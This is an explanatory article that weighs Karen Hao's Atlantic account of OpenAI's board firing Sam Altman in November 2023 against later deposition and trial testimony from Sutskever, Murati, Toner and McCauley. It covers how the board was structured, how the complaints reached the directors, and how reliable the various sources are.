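# Karen Hao's Atlantic account of Sam Altman's 2023 firing from OpenAI

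## The firing and how the article was reported

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days nearly all of the staff had threatened to quit, and the board had appointed two interim chief executives and then reinstated Altman. The directors gave no full explanation at the time, and for more than a year outsiders had to piece the reasons together from leaks and a few interviews.

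On 15 May 2025 The Atlantic published "What Really Happened When OpenAI Turned on Sam Altman", one of the fullest attempts to explain the firing. The journalist Karen Hao adapted the article from her book *Empire of AI*, which came out the following week. It traces the firing to two senior insiders, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who took their concerns about Altman to the board. The magazine also ran the article under the headline "We're Definitely Going to Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI", a remark Hao attributes to Sutskever. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work.) Both headlines belong to the same text, since Briefly's digest entry, *What Really Happened When OpenAI Turned on Sam Altman*, uses the first and summarizes the bunker scene that supplied the second. Several participants have since testified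 under oath in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, so readers can check parts of Hao's account against their testimony.

### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated aim of building AGI for everyone's benefit. Training large models cost far more than the nonprofit could raise, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The nonprofit's board kept control of both. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion by late 2023, held a minority stake and had no seat on the board.

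OpenAI's directors answered to a mission rather than to shareholders who could vote them out, as shareholders can in an ordinary company. When it announced Altman's departure, OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit as "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" and said that most directors were independent and that the independent directors held no equity. Neither Microsoft nor the employees, many of whom held equity, could vote on who ran the company.

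The bylaws also let a majority of directors remove any other director quickly, by written consent, with no warning or formal meeting. The board had nine members at the start of 2023, but the investor Reid Hoffman, the venture capitalist Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd left during the year, and nobody replaced them. That left six directors, so four votes were enough to remove one.

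Three of the six were co-founders who worked at OpenAI. Altman was chief executive and the company's public face. Greg Brockman was president and chaired the board. Sutskever was chief scientist. As a doctoral student of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, he had helped create AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the modern boom in neural networks.

The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Their three votes were not enough to remove Altman unless one of the insiders joined them. Altman and Brockman were unlikely to, so the independent directors needed Sutskever.

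Murati, the chief technology officer, led OpenAI's research, product and safety functions, so she could tell the directors a good deal about how Altman ran the company. She was not on the board, so she had no vote on what to do about it.

### 16 to 22 November 2023

- 16 November: The four directors other than Altman and Brockman met on a 15-minute video call in the afternoon and voted, one by one, to push Altman out. The detail comes from a New York Times reconstruction, which ran in Hawaii as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*.
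- 17 November: At about noon in San Francisco the directors told Altman, again by video. He asked how he could help and promised to support an interim successor, then changed his mind within hours. OpenAI's public statement said that a "deliberative review process" had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chair and was supposed to stay on as an employee, but he quit that same afternoon, as TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal* reported. Three senior researchers resigned too.
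- 18 November: With investors pressing for Altman's return, the directors discussed taking him back. They reportedly agreed in principle to resign, then let the deadline pass.
- 19 November: Altman and Brockman came to the office to negotiate. Murati, two days into the job, was by now trying to rehire them both. The directors instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch.
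- 20 November: Microsoft said that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research team. OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned; one published count has 745 signatures out of about 770 staff. Sutskever signed it as well, and publicly apologized for his part in the board's actions.
- 21–22 November: Late in the evening in San Francisco, the two sides reached a deal. Altman came back as chief executive without a board seat. Bret Taylor, formerly of the software company Salesforce, took the chair of a new board with the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only director to survive from the old one. Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out.

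The board had the legal power to fire Altman and kept that power all week, but it had no leverage over the people it governed. Microsoft learned of the plan only moments beforehand, according to The New Yorker's 2026 investigation. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later recalled that he "couldn't get anything out of anybody". Hoffman, who had left OpenAI's board but was still on Microsoft's, called around looking for evidence of embezzlement or sexual harassment and found neither. Employees also had money at stake, because the firing put in doubt a pending share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let them turn equity into cash. An explanation might not have been enough to hold the company together, but without one the directors had little to counter the threat of a walkout.

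### What outsiders knew by early 2025

On the day Altman returned, Hao gave an interview to the Tech Policy Press podcast. When asked whether anyone outside knew why the board had acted, she told Hendrix (2023), in *The Saga at OpenAI*, "We have no idea, absolutely no idea." She could not say whether Sutskever had started the effort or only delivered the message, and she warned that it was unclear who was behind the stories then reaching the press.

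In the week of the firing, some reports tied it to Q*, a secretive OpenAI project on mathematical reasoning. Others blamed the pace of commercialization, or Altman's attempts to raise billions in the Middle East for a chip venture. In December, The Washington Post reported complaints from senior staff that Altman had been psychologically abusive. "What did Ilya see?" became a refrain among people who follow AI, as Fortune (2024) recalled when Ilya Sutskever left the company the following May. The question was half a joke, but it implied that a single alarming discovery had led to the firing.

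At the end of that month, Toner gave the first detailed explanation from inside the boardroom. In remarks reported by Fortune (2024), she said that after years of incidents, all four directors who fired Altman had concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". She did not attribute the firing to a discovery. She added that two executives, whom she did not name, had brought the board screenshots and other documentation. WilmerHale had concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI released no written report of the investigation, so outsiders could not see which allegations the lawyers had examined or what they had concluded about them.

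By the start of 2025, the public knew that the directors had stopped trusting Altman, but only partly knew which executives had gone to which directors, in what order and with what evidence. More details came out in March, when The Wall Street Journal ran an excerpt from a book by its reporter Keach Hagey. Platformer's headline, *We finally know why Sam Altman was fired from OpenAI*, suggests how long people had been waiting. Hao's article followed about seven weeks after the excerpt.

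### How Hao reported the story

Hao had been covering OpenAI since 2019, when MIT Technology Review sent her to profile the then fairly obscure laboratory. She spent three days in its office and interviewed nearly three dozen people in and around the company. In the profile, published in 2020, she described a gap between OpenAI's public ideals and how it behaved in private. She wrote that many of her sources insisted on anonymity "because they were not authorized to speak or feared retaliation", a passage reproduced in the forum post *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*.

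Hao told Cadwalladr (2026), in *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’*, that OpenAI blacklisted her from interviews after the profile, so she learned early to cover the company without its press office's help. She also said that Altman emailed the staff to say that the piece was bad and would affect fundraising, but that a public fight would only draw more attention to it.

Hao later moved to The Wall Street Journal, then left to write her book. She was in the middle of an interview when news of the firing broke, according to Big Think. Two days later The Atlantic published "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI", which she wrote with staff writer Charlie Warzel from interviews with ten current and former employees. That article presented the crisis mainly as a clash between a faction that wanted to ship products and one that feared the technology. The 2025 article draws on far more interviews and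 puts much more weight on Altman's conduct.

For her book, Hao conducted about 300 interviews with around 260 people, according to *Decolonizing the Future* (Hendrix, 2025). They included some 90 current and former OpenAI employees and executives and about 40 people from Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Scale AI. An interviewer whose transcript appears on Coconote said that 150 of the interviews were with the OpenAI group, which means Hao interviewed many of them more than once. She also had internal emails and Slack messages.

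Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which quotes the article at length, says the article drew on more than 90 current and former employees. They are essentially the same people as in Hao's book, which covers OpenAI's whole history. Far fewer than 90 people can have watched the firing at close range, and only four directors were on the call where the board voted.

Altman would not speak to Hao. She told the news site Mashable, in an interview republished as Creative Collaboration's *‘Empire of AI’ author on OpenAI’s cult of AGI* (2025), that OpenAI at first said it would cooperate but reversed itself after almost six months of talks about interviews. She had told the company at the outset that she would bring a critical perspective and wanted to give it every chance to respond. She thinks OpenAI grew frustrated when she began emailing employees directly, and decided it could skip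 one book since other authors were writing theirs. This is a guess, because the record does not include OpenAI's account of the breakdown.

Shortly before publication, Altman posted on X that OpenAI had taken part in only two of the coming books about it, and complained that some people were "so intent on twisting things". The post did not name Hao or identify any errors. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) asked OpenAI and Sutskever for comment on the excerpt for *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, but neither answered. The reporters note that they had asked outside normal hours.

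### What unnamed insiders can and cannot establish

Hao's sources had good reasons to stay unnamed. Until the practice became public in May 2024, OpenAI used its exit papers to threaten departing employees with the loss of their equity if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. For some, that equity would have been most of what they owned. If Hao had insisted on names, her story would have been much less detailed and probably less critical.

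Accounts of this kind are most reliable on the order of events. Hundreds of people lived through the same five days, their messages carry timestamps, and if one source puts a meeting on the wrong day, others can correct the mistake. Even on 22 November 2023, when Hao had no idea why the board had acted, she could say that the sequence of events was known.

The evidence for what people said to colleagues can also be strong, depending on who heard it. A researcher who was in the room told Hao about the exchange in which Sutskever mentioned a bunker, and two other people told her that he commonly talked about one. This is solid support for the claim that he spoke this way, but weaker support for his exact words, which rest on one person's memory of a meeting in the summer of 2023.

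The article's claims about motive are harder for a reader to assess. Hao attributes her account of Sutskever's loss of faith in Altman to "sources familiar with his thinking", which could mean a friend in whom he confided every week or a colleague who drew conclusions from watching him in meetings. Hao knows which, and presumably weighed the sources accordingly, but a reader can't. Nor can a reader account for the sources' interests. Hao told Hendrix in 2025 that some of the people she interviewed love Altman and some hate him, and an employee waiting on a share sale would see the events of that November differently from a safety researcher who had resigned.

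Showing that people accused Altman of something does not show that the accusation is true. Suppose five employees tell a reporter that Altman misled a colleague about a safety review, but all five heard it from Sutskever. The reporter then has only one source for the claim, because the employees know of it secondhand. They can establish that Sutskever was saying it, which matters a great deal for explaining why the board acted. To establish that Altman misled the colleague, the reporter needs someone who heard him do it or the message he sent.

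Hao's cache of emails and Slack messages will have filled some of these gaps, though readers see only the parts she quoted. The messages cannot make up for Altman's absence. Hao told Mashable that without OpenAI's participation it became much harder to reflect the company's perspective accurately. The article's account of Altman's intentions has to rely on other people's reading of him and on what he wrote at the time.

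## What the article says happened

### The bunker remark

Hao opens with a meeting in the summer of 2023 between Sutskever and a group of new researchers. While laying out a plan, he began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker". One researcher interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. Sutskever replied that OpenAI would definitely build one before it released AGI. In Hao's paraphrase, he explained that governments around the world would want such a powerful technology, so the core scientists working on it would need protection. Sutskever added that "it's going to be optional whether you want to get into the bunker".

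The dialogue comes from the researcher who interrupted, whom Hao does not name. Her two other sources confirmed only that Sutskever often mentioned a bunker. The researcher also told Hao that Sutskever belonged to a group who believed building AGI would bring about a rapture. "Literally, a rapture," the researcher said, and this religious language later appeared in headlines. Sutskever does not use the word in the scene.

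Reporters who repeated the story made it sound both better supported and stranger. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI’s Top Scientist Wanted to “Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI”*, wrote that the two other sources had been present for the exchange, which Hao does not claim. Hetzner and Ivanova attributed the line about optional entry to "people present", but Hao attributes it to one person. NDTV changed the bunker's purpose, saying it would protect researchers from an end-of-the-world "rapture" set off by the technology itself. VICE described Sutskever as bracing for Judgment Day. It is hard to see how a bunker would stop a superintelligent machine, but a shelter from governments trying to seize the technology or its builders would at least address a recognizable danger. Sutskever does not appear to have responded to the story in public.

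Hao uses the remark to show how close Sutskever thought AGI was. It concerns governments and scientists and has little to do with why the board fired Altman, and neither of the complaints she goes on to describe depends on it. She has better evidence of his view. In Slashdot's excerpts, she cites Hinton, on the record, and another person familiar with Sutskever's thinking, who both told her he believed AGI was imminent. By then he was spending half his time on AI safety, after previously spending most of it on making the systems more capable. A chief scientist who expects AGI within a few years has more reason than most to care who is running the company when it arrives.

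### Sutskever's case against Altman

Hao writes that by the middle of 2023, Sutskever had begun to doubt that OpenAI could reach AGI with Altman in charge, or handle it responsibly if it did. According to her unnamed sources, he thought Altman's pattern of behavior was slowing research and eroding any chance of making sound decisions about AI safety.

The complaint about research fits badly with the usual story of the firing, in which cautious scientists tried to stop a businessman from moving too fast. Hao had helped spread that story in her November 2023 article with Warzel. The programmer Simon Willison read that article as strong support for the story in his post *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*. In Hao's 2025 account, Sutskever wants OpenAI to reach AGI and thinks Altman is in the way.

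*Empire of AI* explains how Altman's behavior could slow down research. According to the chapter-by-chapter summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, Sutskever saw a directionless company whose staff distrusted and undercut one another. Part of the trouble was that Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, was rising quickly, and Sutskever felt undermined. Altman seemed to manage the conflict indirectly instead of settling it.

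Altman's handling of the Pachocki dispute gave Sutskever a personal grievance as well as a principled one, and a skeptic could argue that the personal one came first. Hao's sources cannot settle which mattered more to him. He may not have separated the two, since he could have seen Altman's conduct in the dispute as an example of the behavior he was complaining about.

The book adds that Sutskever was also influenced by public allegations against Altman by Altman's sister Annie, which he learned of in the autumn of 2023. Their family denies the allegations. According to the wiki's summary, Sutskever did not claim to know what had happened, but he thought the behavior Annie described might be part of the same pattern as the manipulation he had seen at work. Hao does not present the allegations alone as the cause of the firing.

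### Murati's complaints

Murati's objections came from running the company day to day. In the book, Altman tells each person what they want to hear, agrees to things without checking whether OpenAI can do them, and leaves others to deal with the results. The problem was worst with Microsoft. Murati would plan what OpenAI could realistically deliver, then discover that Altman had privately promised Microsoft something larger or faster. Her teams had to scramble to meet the promise or explain to OpenAI's most important partner why they couldn't.

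She tried telling Altman directly, but he became cold and distant, according to Pedro Doria's wiki. By the autumn she had concluded that the normal channels might not be enough. Her relationship with Brockman was also bad. She had discovered that he tried to push her out during the development of GPT-4.

Murati's complaints also covered safety problems, mainly ones caused by haste. Hao describes Altman as "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency", and her main example is a dispute over the review of the model GPT-4 Turbo. Witnesses later discussed this dispute under oath. Murati did not oppose selling products, since building them was much of her job. This made her a useful witness for the directors, who could not easily attribute her criticism to a general fear of AI.

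### How the complaints reached the board

Sutskever and Murati approached the independent directors separately. The article covers these conversations briefly, while the book recounts them call by call, mostly from Toner's perspective.

In late September 2023, Murati contacted Toner in Washington, and the two met for coffee. Murati mostly gave a routine update on models and money, but she also said that Altman was pushing the company to ship so fast that something bad could happen. Toner did not grasp how serious the warning was. Then Sutskever contacted her, which he had never done before. He was guarded, telling her that OpenAI was trickier than it looked and that the board needed better information. He said that if he were more explicit, she would understand at once why he was being careful.

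In later conversations, Murati and Sutskever became more direct. Murati described Altman as anxious, and manipulative under pressure. She warned Toner not to let one of his allies take the next empty board seat, and to make sure Altman was not the board's only source of information. When Toner suggested milder remedies to Sutskever, such as clearer performance targets and more oversight, he thought Altman would meet any formal target without changing how he behaved. He also warned her that the case would be hard to make because it rested on many small distortions rather than a single damning act.

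They were still talking in late October when a new example came up. Altman complained to Toner about an academic paper she had written. Sutskever later checked with McCauley and found that Altman had apparently misrepresented what McCauley had said about Toner. He called Toner back, and they agreed that the independent directors needed to talk.

Two sentences from these meetings have become the best-known lines in the article. Sutskever said he did not think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". Murati said, "I don't feel comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI." Later writers disagree about who was listening:

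- Slashdot's summary has Sutskever telling three board members.
- The New Yorker's 2026 investigation, as copied on Readwise, has him telling "another board member", in slightly different words.
- Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, wrote that Murati made her remark to "staffers".
- The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project (2025), in *The OpenAI Files*, printed both remarks without naming a listener.

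Nolan's version is almost certainly a slip. Hao places both remarks in the meetings with independent directors, and an executive who told her own staff that she did not trust the chief executive with AGI would have been starting an open revolt. Sutskever seems more likely to have spoken to one person than to three, since in the book he makes his case in one-to-one calls and is very careful about what he says.

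Hao writes that she reviewed meeting notes for Sutskever's remark, but she relies on people familiar with the conversation for Murati's. Notes taken at the time are better evidence of exact wording than memory eighteen months later, although the notes could still be a paraphrase.

Hao reports that Sutskever also sent the directors long dossiers of files and screenshots, which he and Murati had gathered as examples of Altman's behavior. The two had approached the directors separately and with different complaints, but because they collected the written evidence together, they may not have reached their conclusions independently.

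It is less clear that Murati wanted Altman gone. Hao quotes her on whether he should lead OpenAI to AGI, but the quote is not a request to fire him. Murati said in March 2024 that the board had asked for her feedback and that she never supported its actions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024). Her account differs from the book's on who approached whom, but the two are compatible on the firing, since she could have given the board damning feedback without expecting it to fire Altman.

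### What the directors already knew

The directors who received the complaints already had doubts about Altman. Hao reports that they had found he "had not been forthcoming with them about a range of issues". One was a breach of the rules of the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint OpenAI–Microsoft body that reviewed risky model releases before launch. Another was the OpenAI Startup Fund, which carried the company's name but legally belonged to Altman. The directors also believed he had tried to edge D'Angelo off the board, and felt that important information reached them late, incomplete, or by accident.

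The board had meanwhile spent months deadlocked over appointing new safety-minded members to the empty seats.

After the calls in October, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo met almost daily. Sutskever already wanted Altman removed but stayed out of their main discussions so that they could decide without feeling steered by him. This was scrupulous but only partly effective, because he had chosen much of the written evidence they were considering.

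In Hao's account, a series of incidents, rather than any single offense, persuaded the directors to fire Altman. They heard complaints from both the safety and product sides of the company, which made the complaints harder to dismiss as factional. Murati told them that Altman gave different people different pieces of information, so that only he saw the whole picture. She compared him unfavorably with Elon Musk, who she said could be erratic but made his reasoning clear. With Altman, she often could not tell whether a sudden change of direction came from good judgment or a tactical calculation he was keeping to himself.

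The directors thought an ordinary software company might survive a chief executive like Altman. But OpenAI was asking governments and the public to trust it with AGI, and they concluded that it could not ask for that trust if its own senior leaders did not believe what the chief executive told them. Anyone who thinks AGI is far off, or that OpenAI is an ordinary software company with an unusual charter, will find the same evidence much less compelling, because many chief executives overpromise to partners and play colleagues off against each other and still keep their jobs.

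### Why the firing collapsed

Hao writes that "for a brief moment, OpenAI's future was an open question." She blames the collapse first on the board's failure to explain itself. Employees learned of the firing at almost the same time as the public. At a staff meeting afterward, Sutskever repeated the official line that Altman had not been consistently candid, but would not say about what. People speculated about the reason, and one guess was that Altman was about to run for office.

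Employees feared that the company would fall apart before it achieved what they had joined it to do. Some also feared losing the chance to sell equity worth millions of dollars. Once Microsoft had extended its job offer to anyone who wanted to follow Altman and Brockman, staff could threaten to leave at little risk to themselves.

The staff letter supports Hao's view that the board's silence was important. Its signatories, including Murati, accused the directors of failing to provide evidence of wrongdoing, negotiating in bad faith and being willing to destroy the company (Fortune, 2023). The letter gives much less support to her claim that money motivated some employees. Nobody would expect employees to cite their share sale in a public ultimatum, so Hao has to rely on what people told her in private.

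Hao writes that Sutskever's resolve "immediately started to crack" when he was "faced with the possibility of OpenAI falling apart", and that he began pleading with the other directors to reconsider. The pleading was private, so the only evidence for it comes from Hao's sources, but his public apology and his signature on the letter show that he changed his mind. Al-Sibai attributed the change to an effort to "save his skin". That may be part of it, but Hao's explanation fits better with the complaints she attributes to Sutskever. He had turned on Altman partly because he thought Altman was keeping OpenAI from reaching AGI. If most of the researchers left for Microsoft, OpenAI would not reach it either, and Altman would be leading the effort from inside a much larger company with no nonprofit board above him.

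Hao concludes that Altman came back because "there was no other way to save OpenAI". People inside the company began calling the episode "The Blip".

### Hao's argument about who governs AI

Hao ends the article by arguing that the events of November 2023 show how far "a power struggle among a tiny handful of Silicon Valley elites" is shaping the future of AI. She thinks the results have been bad and that "OpenAI today has become everything that it said it would not be". As evidence, she points to the company's growing secrecy about its research and its influence on rivals, which have also stopped publishing meaningful technical details. She also cites studies available in spring 2025 that found generative AI had not made most workers more productive and was weakening their critical thinking.

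This argument mostly doesn't depend on the story of the firing. The productivity studies could be right or wrong whether or not Hao's account of Sutskever and Murati is accurate. The argument is part of a larger one in her book *Empire of AI*, which describes a new age of empire in which only a few giant companies can afford the computing power, data and labor that AI requires. Readers can reject that thesis and still accept her reconstruction of who said what to the board.

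Her reporting supports part of the conclusion. Four directors decided in private to remove the head of a company that says it is building AGI for all of humanity, and the public had no say in that decision or its reversal. But "tiny handful" describes the people who fired Altman better than it describes those who brought him back. Hundreds of employees and one of the world's largest companies took part in his return. They were hardly representative of humanity, but they were a much broader group than the board.

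Hao also suggests that OpenAI might have turned away from aggressive commercialization if Altman had not returned. That is speculation, and her own account gives some reason to doubt it. Murati, the directors' first choice to replace Altman, had spent years building OpenAI's products and its partnership with Microsoft. She objected to promises the company could not keep, and a better-organized OpenAI might have sold just as much.

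## What sworn testimony and court exhibits show

In *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had helped to fund. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed his claims without ruling on their merits.

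The court did not have to decide whether the board was right to fire Altman, but both sides cared how the jurors saw the firing. Musk wanted Altman removed from OpenAI, and his lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, as Axios reported in *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. OpenAI argued that Musk was trying to undermine a competitor of his own company, xAI, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). OpenAI benefited if the firing looked hasty and badly researched. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo drew out Sutskever's accusations against Altman, and OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked Sutskever how many of them he had checked.

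Unlike most of Hao's sources, the witnesses gave their names and risked prosecution if they lied, but this did not make their memories more reliable. Sutskever gave his deposition on 1 October 2025, almost two years after the firing, and often said he did not remember. The published transcript is also incomplete, breaking off after Molo asks why the board agreed to resign and reinstate Altman and resuming at page 300.

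Some of the witnesses had money at stake as well. Sutskever still owned a share of OpenAI, worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. He had also founded an AI company, Safe Superintelligence, so he had a financial interest in both OpenAI and a competitor. Murati was running another rival, Thinking Machines Lab.

### The Sutskever memo

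Hao writes that Sutskever had begun to doubt Altman by the middle of 2023, but Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year", which dates his doubts to the autumn of 2022 or earlier. He would not call it planning, because for most of that time he did not think it was feasible. He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and he got one after the departures of 2023.

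The earlier date also rules out Annie Altman's allegations as the original reason Sutskever considered replacing her brother. According to Hao's book, Sutskever learned of the allegations in the autumn of 2023, when he had already been thinking about replacing Altman for many months.

Sutskever said in his deposition that he first described his concerns to the independent directors in conversation. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, then asked whether he had screenshots, and Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo. He began it by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever said in answer to Molo that he had thought "termination" was the appropriate action.

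Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, using a form of disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also sent the board a similar memo criticizing Brockman. His lawyers had a copy of that memo, but Musk's lawyers had not received one when Sutskever testified.

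According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever confirmed at the trial on 11 May 2026 that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, and said he had discussed it with Murati "for a long time". The headline goes further than his deposition, in which he said he had considered the idea for a year and had collected screenshots after the directors asked for them. He also told the jury that Altman's behavior was "not conducive to any grand goal", including building AGI safely. This is close to the reasoning Hao's unnamed sources attributed to him.

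### How much of it came from Murati

The testimony confirms Hao's report that Sutskever and Murati assembled written evidence for the directors, but it also shows that their contributions were unequal. Sutskever said that Murati had given him most or all of the screenshots, including texts between Altman and Brockman, and that he "fully believed the information that Mira was giving me".

Eddy asked Sutskever which claims in the memo he had checked. Sutskever had written, for example, that Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman once ran, had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it, so the directors received Lightcap's account through two other people. Murati was also the source for a claim about why Brockman had left the payments company Stripe,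 and Sutskever did not ask Brockman about it.

In another section, "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback", Sutskever described meetings between Murati and Altman that a colleague, Diane Yoon, had attended, but he did not speak to Yoon. He had suggested in the memo that the directors might want to talk to certain people, but he did not know whether they had and recalled no discussion with them about it. Asked why he had not approached the people he named, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

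Sutskever knew some things firsthand. He was a party to the dispute over Jakub Pachocki's rise, and he testified that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the rival company Anthropic, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these demands and thought he should have refused outright, although he admitted that he did not know the demands precisely.

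For much of the memo, though, the directors had only Murati's word, and Sutskever's signature made her evidence look better supported than it was.

### The GPT-4 Turbo safety review

Hao's main example of Altman cutting corners on safety is the review of GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4. In a video deposition that the jury watched on 6 May 2026, Murati said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). When a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

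Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021 and later became its chief strategy officer. She found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB. Peters does not name the model, but the same claim about the legal department appears in Sutskever's and McCauley's depositions, where it concerns GPT-4 Turbo.

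Murati gave Sutskever screenshots, and he put them in the memo under the title "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". He did not speak to Jason Kwon. In his deposition, he said he did not know whether the DSB had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. When Eddy asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, Sutskever said, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." At the time he had thought he knew, but only through "secondhand knowledge".

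He did not withdraw the accusation. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no. He said he had learned the importance of firsthand knowledge and now regarded secondhand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

Murati took part in both conversations, so she is a good witness to what Altman and Kwon each told her, but not to what Kwon told Altman. If Kwon was vague or Altman misunderstood him, Altman could have told Murati something false without lying. Kwon could help settle this, but he does not appear to have given a public account, and press reports of Altman's testimony include no answer to the claim.

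Murati's testimony supports only part of what Hao suggests. Altman told her something untrue that could have let the model skip a review, and the review went ahead because she checked. Hao's suggestion that he was trying to avoid the review "for expediency" remains an inference about his motive.

Other people added to the claim as they repeated it. The day after the jury heard Murati's testimony, Molo asked an expert on nonprofit governance to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider article reposted by SarkariForms, connects Altman's statement about the legal department to a launch in India, but McCauley's deposition treats the India release as a separate incident involving a test of GPT-4.

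### Murati's reasons

Murati put her objections to Altman in writing more than a year before the firing. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes a document dated 30 September 2022, which she apparently shared with him, in which she complained of "constant panic around our projects, people, goals". She wrote that OpenAI talked about focus but kept changing priorities and moving people around, so in practice it tried to do everything fast. She also asked Altman to bring his concerns about her work to her instead of letting her hear them from others.

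She also objected to how OpenAI was pursuing its top goal, $100 million in revenue. She described Altman's position as "it didn't matter how we got to this number". According to Heath (2026) in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, Musk's lawyers said in a filing that Microsoft had made that sum a condition of its next $10 billion commitment.

The document supports the book's account that Murati tried to raise her criticisms with Altman directly before she went to the board. Her testimony about her motives matches Hao's account less well. She stood by her criticisms but called them "completely management related", and said she had been asking Altman to lead clearly and not undermine her ability to do her job. Hao portrays her as also worried about safety, and quotes her as uncomfortable with Altman leading OpenAI to AGI.

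The two versions may differ less than they seem to. An executive who cannot rely on what her boss says about a safety review has a management problem, and it could become a safety problem if she fails to catch the error. Still, Murati's description is a reason not to count her among the people who turned on Altman because they feared the technology. She also testified that after his return Altman still put off or avoided difficult decisions and told people what they wanted to hear, as Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) noted in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

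### What the directors knew for themselves

Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever contacted her, and that the directors acted on a "pattern of behavior" and not on any one act. Hao says much the same. McCauley's deposition is more specific. In excerpts that Heath published, she agreed that six incidents had contributed to the decision:

- Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
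- He said that the DSB had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
- He did not disclose that a GPT-4 test had gone ahead in India without DSB review.
- He did not tell the board before OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- He misrepresented McCauley as saying that Toner should obviously leave the board.
- He misrepresented the legal department's position on GPT-4 Turbo.

A lawyer supplied this wording, and McCauley mostly answered "Yes". She was more careful about GPT-4 Turbo, saying the directors had seen "screenshots to that effect".

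The directors did not need Murati as a source for every item on the list. They knew whether Altman had told them about ChatGPT, for instance, and Toner said she learned of its release from screenshots on Twitter. The weakness that Eddy exposed in the memo therefore matters less to the board's case as a whole.

Toner also described in detail the attempt to remove D'Angelo, which Hao mentions only briefly. The directors had agreed that close involvement with a company training competing frontier models would be an unacceptable conflict of interest. Poe, a product of D'Angelo's company Quora, used other companies' models and did not train its own. In April 2023 Altman nevertheless emailed the board suggesting that D'Angelo's conflict had grown too large. When Toner objected, Brockman gave a different reason, that D'Angelo's dual role as customer and director was causing communication problems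 inside OpenAI.

Altman agreed to discuss the problem with D'Angelo. Toner later learned that Altman had complained only about Poe's use of Anthropic's models. She concluded that he and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active in overseeing the company.

Toner's account of the OpenAI Startup Fund also adds to Hao's. At a dinner, other founders and investors asked D'Angelo how the fund worked. He emailed the board to find out, and in the exchange that followed, the directors learned that Altman owned it. Altman had been serving as a supposedly independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI, and Toner thought he should have told the board about his ownership.

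Sutskever's testimony complicates the book's account of the dispute over Toner's academic paper. He said he had thought the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish. He had discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board and, at least at one point, had supported her leaving. Altman may have misrepresented McCauley, but he did not make up the discontent with Toner.

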